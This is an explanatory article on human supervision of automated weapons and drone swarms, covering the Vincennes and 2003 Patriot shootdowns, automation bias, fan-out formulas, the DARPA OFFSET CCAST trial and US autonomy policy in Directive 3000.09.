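- The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. The room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late.
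- The officer who would normally have coordinated air defence was new to the job. Rogers's change to the seating had left him mostly operating a console, and he pressed "engage" four times without first selecting a weapon.

The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat because it would not pass close to his ship and was sending out no radar signals, and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his sailors thought it was a pilgrim flight and said they had told an officer, but he did not remember hearing this. The Sides was not in a gunfight, so its crew had more attention to spare.

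The radio warnings gave the pilot little chance to correct the mistake. Many went out on a military distress frequency and others on the civilian one, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring during a busy climb. The warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by course and speed, so a pilot who heard one might not have known it was for him.

### How much the errors mattered

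Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement that the errors had not decided the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been assumed hostile, because it came from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was ignoring warnings. It could have attacked even from 13,000 feet and 9 miles away. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computers.

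Crowe's argument is reasonable as a defence of Rogers, but it shows how much the label mattered. The label came from a standing rule for people, the task force guidance to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", however slowly it flew. The narrow rule in the computer would never have given Flight 655 that label. An airliner whose pilot was not listening had no good way to lose the label. The best evidence in Flight 655's favour was its steady climb, and Fogarty's report calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is harmless. The crew's mistaken belief that it was descending removed that evidence in the last half-minute. Crist later ordered a correction to the guidance on Iranian tracks.

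The investigators recommended no punishment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, officials faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

Crowe concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, which does not settle whether the design was good. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so he had to look at a smaller display or trust someone who had. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and finding a way to make the identification device follow the selected track. Crowe wanted engineers to separate the crucial information from the rest. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as two of its four cases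 to argue that flaws in system acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. The identification device that kept receiving signals from the airport is a good example of such a flaw, but the officer's failure to look at his own screen is not.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a land-based system that defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

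Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that an engineer at the main contractor told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the US briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody had approved the start of a battle, Safeguard's computer controlled most of it. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, with few harmless objects in the way, but Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

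The automatic mode also left operators few points at which they could influence a decision. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each shot, so crews switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns.

The Army came home confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the known problems with people supervising automated systems and urged developers to be cautious with the automatic mode. The Army reduced the experience level and training of its crews.

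Psychologists call the resulting habit automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even when other evidence contradicts it. They distinguish errors of omission, when nobody acts because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, when somebody follows a wrong instruction from the machine. They use Patriot as an example of commission and Aegis as a case in which bias against the automation did harm. By comparing the two services, they show that the bias can come from an organisation's training and procedures as well as from the person at the console.

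### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns.

The first friendly aircraft shot down was a British Tornado jet, and both crew members died. Patriot batteries were not assigned to defend against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against radar-homing missiles such as the HARM. The system classified the Tornado as one of these missiles, so the Patriot crew had permission to shoot.

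The crew had few ways to check the classification. The main electronic test was Mode IV, an encrypted query that friendly military aircraft should answer automatically. The board found that it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A missing answer was therefore weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The board also found that the links and software needed to compare a crew's track with data from other radars did not exist. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The crew could also use its own judgement, but the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

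After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. This added a check before automatic firing, but the signal for it was ambiguous.

In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker near the end of its flight. There was no missile to find, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as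 Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

To the officer, the order meant "prepare", but because the batteries were in automatic mode, it had the effect of "fire". In Tryon's fleet, by contrast, everyone knew that an order took effect when the flags were hauled down. Limiting the automatic mode to ballistic missiles did not help, because the system had wrongly classified its target as one.

The board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives no timings for either shot. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". After hours of watching, people are slow to notice that something is wrong and slow to step in.

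An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters, finding that he had enough evidence to end the attack after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. He argued that the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. Responsibility is hard to assign when a person formally holds a veto but depends on a machine for information about events. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats accountability as one of the ethical pitfalls that designers of such systems should consider.

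In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which bombed a radar in response. The board says the pilot had also misidentified the battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

The board reported nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles over 30 days and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, more than 4,000 for each engagement. Each of the coalition's 60 or so Patriot batteries might observe many of these flights, so there were millions of chances to make a mistake.

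Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so a crew could watch the system for weeks without seeing it make a serious error. But its 11 engagements were against nine real missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five was against a friend. Watching thousands of harmless flights gave operators little basis for deciding whether to believe the system when it reported an attack.

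Hawley recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team told him his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". His account could look like an attempt to vindicate his own warnings, but the board, which did not include him, agreed with its main point. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, that its operators were trained to trust it, and that this suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq.

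### The case for automatic fire, and what changed

Hawley accepts the strong argument for keeping the automatic mode against ballistic missiles. He argues that operators who approve every shot or interfere too often could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. Distrusting the system can also let a missile through.

Patriot's record against its intended targets in 2003 supports him. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. The board noted that the missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. The strongest reason for automatic fire is the threat of a mass attack, and nine such missiles were a weak test of how Patriot would handle one.

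In response to the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could then fire only with its specific permission, and Hawley writes that there is often not enough time to get this against a ballistic missile. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the restriction was never tested against one.

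The board recommended keeping the automation but giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair Mode IV, share more information between air defence systems and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors would help because they do not depend on anyone making the right decision in the last minute.

The Army changed Patriot's procedures to add more oversight of each decision to fire. It accepted that the system could be wrong, taught trainees how to question the system's classifications, and added cases like those of 2003 to their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and operators still moved on before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistake when events did not follow the script.

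He was also sceptical of the official requirement for "positive human control" over such systems. Nobody had clearly defined the term, and he thought it could mean little more in practice than having somebody at the console. He considered an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

### Approval and veto in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effects of the control method from the stress and bad luck of a real battle. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise simulated unmanned aircraft by controlling them manually, approving each action the computer proposed, or letting the computer act unless they objected. People performed clearly better in some respects when they approved each action than with either of the other methods. The result fits Hawley's view that people are poor at monitoring a machine they rarely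 need to correct, though supervising simulated drones is much less demanding than missile defence.

A related experiment concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was designing so that controllers could redirect it in flight. Cummings and Guerlain note in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that a single strike might involve 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which missile to send, and nobody had yet done this job.

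They split the decision into parts. A computer could quickly rule out missiles that had too little fuel or the wrong warhead, so they proposed automating that step and telling the controller the result. But when choosing the best of the remaining missiles, the controller might have information that the computer lacked, such as an intelligence report that a more important target would soon appear. They therefore advised against letting the computer act by default at this stage, even if the controller had a limited time to veto its choice.

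Cummings and Guerlain then tested whether even a recommendation would help. They trained 70 engineering students for about an hour and a half and excluded six who did poorly in a quiz. The other 64 chose missiles for new targets using a printed table of information. One version showed only the data, while the other also marked suggested choices with icons. The results showed a potential for automation bias, and the version with suggestions did not necessarily lead to better performance.

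The study compared advice with no advice, so it does not show that approval is safer than a veto. The participants were students using paper displays, and they faced no real attack. The study is relevant to Patriot because the bias appeared even though the computer could not act by itself.

Later laboratory studies of supervisory control have found much the same. Automated aids improved performance and reduced workload, but complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of the degree of automation. More highly automated aids also made it harder for people to take over manually when the aids were unavailable.

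The Tomahawk's designers kept automation of the final choice to a minimum, so the controller would compare the suitable missiles and pick one. This let the controller apply their own knowledge to the decision, but every new target would take some of their time.

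## How many vehicles one person can direct

Anyone directing several drones or ground robots has the same problem as the Tomahawk controller. Researchers began to measure it once the machines could do enough alone that their operators had spare time. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, the roboticist Julie Adams recalls that in the early 1990s her field mostly wanted fully autonomous robots, and that a project on how people would work with them was unusual. In the mid-2000s, when a single military drone still took several people to operate, the Pentagon's long-term plans called for one person to control several drones.

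### The fan-out formula

Researchers usually estimate fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, worked with a close relative of neglect time that they called activity time, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, studied how an operator could spend the free time on other robots. The usual formula is:

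fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can operate alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. The formula gives 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 drones. After attending to the first drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to attend to the other six.

This schedule has no slack. The operator is busy every second, and the drones need help in a perfect rotation. In practice two of them will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this to the formula:

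fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds for the operator, the number one person can direct drops to 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell meant even this corrected number only as an upper limit. Research they cite on operator workload leads to a similar figure. People perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and five of these drones would keep the operator busy for 100 seconds in every 140, or 71%.

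A vehicle can wait because its operator is busy with another one or has not noticed a problem. To find out which matters more, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most officers or officer cadets, supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew a pre-set plan, and 7 or 13 events in each half-hour session forced the operator to change it. Some operators had only a table of times, and others had a timeline. A third group also received warnings about busy periods, with suggestions for spreading out the work. For the last group, the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

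Unnoticed problems caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35 for queues. In the busier sessions they accounted for 72% of all waiting time. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, with the smallest cut for operators who only had to veto. The operators who received warnings and suggestions struggled badly because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Each group had only three people, so the experiment is weak evidence about which display is best. The result for unnoticed problems is more convincing, because their share of the waiting did not differ significantly between the groups.

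Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, gave another reason the formulas are too optimistic. Neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. If the operator in the example distrusts the drones and checks each one every 60 seconds, the first formula gives 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4, although the machines would allow 7. If the operator trusts them for too long, some perform badly. In an experiment, the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out, and the error grew as the operator's estimate moved further from what the robot could do.

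All these formulas count things that need separate attention, and a group of vehicles can count as one. If the operator attends to groups of ten and the times stay the same, seven groups make 70 drones. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found in three experiments that directing large numbers requires such grouping, but that operators then see less of individual vehicles and have less control over them.

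The vehicles in a group must also coordinate with each other. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) repeats an example in which two robots push a box by its corners, and an operator must keep switching between them to keep the box straight. In tasks like this, the operator's work can grow faster than the number of robots.

### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people work with automation, developed a way of giving orders to groups called Playbook. The idea comes from team sports. An American football team rehearses its plays in advance, so the quarterback can start one by calling its name and then adjust it to the weather or to what the defence is doing.

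A play in Playbook is a task that planners have already broken down into smaller tasks. The operator can call it by name and let the software work out the rest, or specify some details first. Playbook lets the operator choose how much to delegate with each order, whereas the veto experiments of the same period compared fixed degrees of automation.

This partly solves the problem of the commander who wants a group to surround building 14 but leave the east gate open. The play for surrounding a building could include a setting for which of four sides to leave open, if any. The 100 possible orders to surround a building would become 500. With the 500 orders for the other five tactics, that makes 1,000, which still fits into ten bits. But using the setting takes the commander time.

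### How CCAST divided the work

The largest published test of this approach came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. It aimed to give small infantry units up to 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Military drones at the time needed at least one operator each, though there had been some progress in experiments. Taranta and colleagues note that a team of two had flown 50 drones, and *GURU* (2026) describes another DARPA programme, CODE, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft.

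Two teams built complete systems for OFFSET. The team led by the company Raytheon BBN called its system CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes it in detail. The vehicles were small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each. The commander sat or stood in a nearby building, out of sight of the vehicles, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town.

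CCAST's tactic library held ready-made behaviours such as watching a building from outside, surrounding it, exploring its interior or following something. Simpler tactics made vehicles stop, go to a place or return to the launch area. The commander chose a tactic from a menu and specified details such as a building or an area drawn on the model.

A program called the dispatcher turned the tactic call into instructions for particular vehicles. The commander could name the vehicles individually, name a labelled group, or let the dispatcher look for nearby vehicles with the right equipment. To watch a building, for example, it needed drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera, but they could be any model. Each vehicle then planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it without the commander doing anything.

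Before the mission, the team wrote a plan that combined many tactics and refined it in a simulator. Some tactics started with the mission, and some started when earlier tactics were complete. Others waited for a signal, which appeared in the headset as a red button with a raised cover. The commander pressed the button when conditions seemed right.

*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) fully describes the headset interface, which Miller helped create. The commander usually worked with groups of vehicles. Vehicles that shared a tactic had the same colour and a single handle, and a small symbol showed each vehicle's battery, equipment and connection when the commander pointed at it.

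### A search of four districts

In a made-up mission, a commander has to find a radio transmitter hidden in a town, which planners have divided into four districts. In phase one, eight drones and two ground robots examine the outside of the buildings in each district. In phase two, six more drones surround the suspicious part of a district, and four ground robots go in to search it. Each district has its own signal for each phase, so the plan has eight signals.

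1. The commander sends the phase-one signal for the north district and waits for its vehicles to clear the launch area. The other three districts follow in turn, which reduces the risk of collisions. Forty vehicles are now out.
2. Ten minutes later a drone in the east district finds an aerial on a roof. The headset shows where.
3. The commander checks the report and sends the phase-two signal for the east. Six drones form a ring.
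4. The four ground robots start when the ring is complete. This is a condition in the plan, so they do not need another signal.

One commander has moved fifty vehicles with five signals. If each signal takes five seconds, giving the orders takes 25 seconds. Choosing a destination for each vehicle separately, at ten seconds each, would take more than eight minutes, which is much of the 10 to 20 minutes that CCAST's drones could fly on a battery.

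The commander must approve the move from one phase to the next (in the loop) and can intervene while a phase is running (on the loop). Withholding a signal is the easiest way to prevent a mistake. If the drones find a crowd in the east district, for example, the commander does not signal phase two to begin.

Suppose the aerial is on a building that straddles the border between the east and south districts. Neither phase-two plan covers the whole building, so the commander has to call a tactic for it. This might take 20 seconds if the dispatcher chooses the vehicles, or two minutes if the commander picks ten by hand after checking the battery, camera and position of each. CCAST's commanders also had to call tactics in the field to deal with new information, because they could not rewrite the mission plan from the headset.

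### The November 2021 trial

DARPA held OFFSET's final exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. CCAST's team had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), it had 139 drones and 44 ground robots, for a total of 183. The team could add simulated vehicles, which looked almost the same as real ones to the commander.

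The vehicles had to gather clues, find a valuable target and secure it. Printed square tags, similar to QR codes, stood for everything of interest, from building names to enemy fighters and bombs. Some tags had radio beacons that could put a vehicle out of action until a "medic" revived it.

Two commanders took turns in shifts of one to three and a half hours. Adams and colleagues collected data on twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. A chest strap measured the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background noise. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. Every five seconds, software combined them with a figure for visual workload into a single score. A score of 60 or more counted as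 overload and 25 or less as underload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload and none showed underload. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates. As a share of all the estimates it is 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The overload was very unevenly spread, as five of the shifts show:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Overload estimates | Share |
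|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 8 a.m. | Up to 93 real, plus simulated | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10 a.m., with official visitors | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon, with network failures | Changed repeatedly | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 1.30 p.m., two commanders (one measured) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

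The same commander worked the first two shifts in the table and was overloaded far more with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. The comparison is rough because the team was missing a part on 11 November and couldn't record speech, so it used a typical value instead. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of vehicles was not the main factor in the overload.

### What overloaded the commanders

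In her later interview, Adams said that workload rose while a commander prepared a play and fell sharply once the order had gone out. Launching a mission plan barely changed workload, because the commander only had to press a button. One commander agreed that the plan was little work but said that anxiety was "really high as the mission kicks off", since one wrong signal could do a lot of harm.

Choosing vehicles by hand was the worst part of preparing a play. Both commanders mentioned it, and one described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the dispatcher to choose. The dispatcher did not distinguish between real and simulated vehicles, so on one shift the commander had to pick out simulated drones individually, knowing that an error could launch a real one near the safety crew. Placing a ground robot within a couple of feet of a tag was also laborious.

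These pressures combined during the shift with official visitors on 16 November. The team wanted to impress the visitors by keeping as many vehicles as possible moving for the first half-hour. When the commander launched the plan at ten o'clock, many vehicles got in each other's way near the launch area. He would normally have let them sort themselves out, but this time he began calling tactics early to clear the jams. Of the estimates from the 35-minute visit, 16% showed overload.

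The highest score of that shift came at 10.07, when he was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck and whether those flying home had finished their work or been put out of action. He had to work this out himself, much as the operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had to notice problems without being alerted to them.

The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, happened the next day, when almost nothing was flying. The radio network kept failing and the team kept restarting the system, while the tactics the commander tried to issue did not go through. After another restart he launched the mission plan at 1.31 p.m., but the headset did not show where the vehicles were. In gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, an older type of drone began falling from the sky. He could not start ordering those drones home until 1.37, when the display was working again.

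Talking to colleagues also took effort, especially when one of them switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new orders. Commanders had to turn their attention from the virtual town, work out what the colleague wanted and then find their place again.

Dividing the town between two commanders on 18 November eased the workload of one of them. The team measured his workload, and he never reached overload, even though that shift had the most vehicles of any. The other commander thought his workload had gone up, because he had to explain what he was doing and work out who had caused things that happened near the boundary.

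### How far the result goes

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" Their trial gives strong evidence that a trained person can use prepared plans and tactics to keep dozens of real vehicles working in a town for hours. Several features of the trial make it hard to conclude much more than that.

Both commanders had worked on the project since it began in 2017 and had helped build the system. They used the interface three to eight hours a week, so they knew, for example, how the route planner was likely to go wrong. Soldiers with a few weeks of training would probably call tactics more slowly and notice faults later. The 2003 Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted software they did not understand well.

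The design assumed the commander would be close to the fighting and have a fast, dependable data link. But the vehicles lost contact whenever buildings blocked their view of the base station, and the whole network failed several times. On some shifts the positions on the display were half a minute or more out of date. One commander said, "We were flying blind." Nobody was jamming the link at Fort Campbell, and an enemy who did would make these problems much worse.

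The tags made targets easy to recognise, because a printed code identifies the object whenever a camera can read it. Real people and vehicles are harder to identify and may hide. If recognition software reported false targets or gave only probabilities, the commander would have to check more targets. Adams and colleagues expect that this could raise workload and that live video would too. They had tried video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the vehicles were often out of contact.

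The headset also had no eye tracker, so the team could not measure visual workload and used a typical value from an earlier model. That value was fixed however much the commander had to look at, so the estimates probably missed some workload peaks in a job that depends heavily on sight. Stress raised the estimates, because the software counted a fast heartbeat as physical effort. The 3% figure could therefore be too low or too high.

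The number 100 also needs a qualification. The commander launched 74 different real vehicles while the visitors watched on 16 November. He reached 103 later in the shift, after the team had added 30 simulated vehicles, which never got stuck and always carried out their commands. CCAST launched 110 on 18 November, but with two commanders. Adams said in the interview that the team had deployed more than 100 at once during the exercise.

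Taranta and colleagues report a higher count for the other OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman. One user controlled 174 real vehicles at the same event, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The team's system also used tactics that broke down into simpler actions, and the team drew on playbook designs. Its vehicles messaged each other directly, whereas two CCAST vehicles side by side could communicate only if both were connected to the base station.

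The commander also had help. Colleagues changed batteries, watched for accidents, looked after the network and walked among the drones with a device that revived them. One team member told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. The fan-out formula includes only the person giving the vehicles orders, so a ratio of 100 vehicles to one commander does not mean that one person can field 100 vehicles.

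Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams as saying that workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". *GURU* emphasises the repeated crossings and argues that systems should therefore be designed around the commander's limits. Both descriptions are accurate. A few minutes of overload matter little in a search for printed tags, but the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. Before the final exercise, Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021) had warned in *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on 'Many-Agent' Control Applications* that real-world research with 50 or more vehicles was scarce, while many organisations were rushing to deploy them.

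### Orders that come too soon

The fan-out formula assumes that a vehicle does worse the longer its operator ignores it. A swarm, whose members adjust to one another, can instead improve for a while when left alone. It needs time to settle after an order, and a new order that arrives before it has settled can leave it worse off than if the operator had done nothing. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, proposes estimating it from the time since the last order, how accurately the swarm is heading in the intended direction, and how well it is holding together.

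Suppose ten drones are flying north in a line. Only the first hears the commander, and each of the others copies the drone in front one second later. If the commander orders a turn to the east, the tenth drone turns nine seconds after the first. If the commander changes the order to south after four seconds, one drone is heading south, four east and five still north. Drones that steer by their neighbours then have conflicting headings to match, and the swarm can stretch or break apart. If the commander waits nine seconds, all ten are heading east when the next turn begins.

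An order to a swarm can come too early as well as too late. If a swarm takes 30 seconds to settle after an order and starts to drift after 120, the operator should send the next order between those two times. Managing a few swarms may even help, because the operator has something else to do while each one settles. The risk of stepping in too early is greatest for an anxious commander with only one swarm to watch.

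CCAST's vehicles mostly planned their own routes and did not steer by their neighbours, so the idea applies to them only loosely. Still, the commander followed the same reasoning when he left blocked vehicles to free themselves, as he usually did, but he intervened when he wanted to impress visitors. There is no record of whether the vehicles would have cleared the jams sooner without him.

More recent work supports giving orders to a group as a whole. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people moved a simulated swarm with a robot that herded it like a sheepdog. They reported less workload when they chose ready-made movements for the robot than when they steered it directly. The swarm split into smaller groups when its members had only a weak tendency to stay together, and some people wanted to be able to take over the steering when it scattered. This is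 a small example of Perkins's trade-off, since the easier method gave people less control when they most wanted it.

### When the number of vehicles changes

Most laboratory studies keep the number of vehicles fixed, but in the field vehicles break down, run out of power or arrive as reinforcements. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. The researchers recruited 34 people online for two studies. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

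In the first study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Hunt and colleagues compared workload ratings for clips with the same number of drones, depending on how many the previous clip had shown. People who had just gone up to 12 drones from 10, for example, generally gave the workload the same rating as people who had already been watching 12, or a lower one. Those who had come down from 14 rated it the same or higher. Accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that small increases help people adjust to a larger swarm, and that the strain of a larger swarm lingers after a small decrease.

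In the second study, 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 at a time. Changes of four affected workload much as in the first study, though less clearly for decreases. With changes of eight or more, these effects disappeared, and accuracy began to fall after an increase and rise after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues think a large change shocks people into starting afresh. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

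Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones gradually, and use large changes to clear the lingering strain. The results support the first suggestion fairly well. The second is riskier, at least for increases, because a sudden jump in numbers made people less accurate as well as more alarmed. The effects were modest, and the participants only watched the drones, without giving orders or having any reason to care what happened to them. The researchers point out that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

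A sudden fall in numbers also affects a commander differently, because he or she is responsible for the vehicles. Participants watching the clips felt relieved when there were fewer drones to follow. At Fort Campbell, when many vehicles dropped out of action soon after the launch on 16 November, the commander had to find out which ones had gone, whether they could return and what to send in their place.

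## Rules for human supervision and the argument over speed since 2012

Experiments can show how many vehicles one person can direct, but not how much of the decision to use force that person should make. The main U.S. rule on this is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense issued the first version in 2012 and replaced it in 2023.

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also pointed out the missing definition.

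US officials defend the flexible wording. The government said in 2018 that the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations, and that people can exercise judgement without hands-on control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can make all of these decisions before an engagement begins, much as Nelson did in his memorandum.

### Which weapons need special approval

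The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon still classes a weapon as autonomous if a human "on the loop" can override it, but this supervision can make the weapon easier to approve.

Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Several kinds of weapon need only the ordinary approvals:

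| Kind of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets an operator has selected, and has no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised, and defends crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks by firing at equipment | No |
| Supervised, and defends uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment | No |
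| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

Patriot's automatic mode fits the second row. The restriction to equipment prevents a weapon from selecting people as targets but does not protect people inside the equipment. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 would have counted as equipment, though it had two people on board.

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) compares the 2012 and 2023 versions line by line. Scharre led the working group that drafted the first one. He points out that the 2012 exemption for supervised defences required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could, for example, shut it down by hand. Since 2023 a weapon can defend a base over a network from somewhere else. It can also defend an uncrewed vessel without senior review, even when no sudden or mass attack is under way.

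This matters when one person supervises many units. Suppose a faulty launcher fires at a wrong target every three seconds, and its supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice, understand and stop it. By then it has fired five times, or forty times in total if eight launchers under the same supervisor share the fault. A crew on the spot might cut the power, but a remote supervisor depends on a working link.

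Other changes made the directive stricter. Weapons must now complete their attacks within the geographic area, as well as the time, the commander intended. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon without limits on time and place. A major change to an approved weapon's software, targets or surroundings also requires a new review.

The 2023 revision softened the wording on testing, requiring tests and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, where the 2012 version required them to "ensure" it. One official called the whole revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

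The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to check that each weapon is lawful.

### When communications fail

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if communications weakened or failed, they would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

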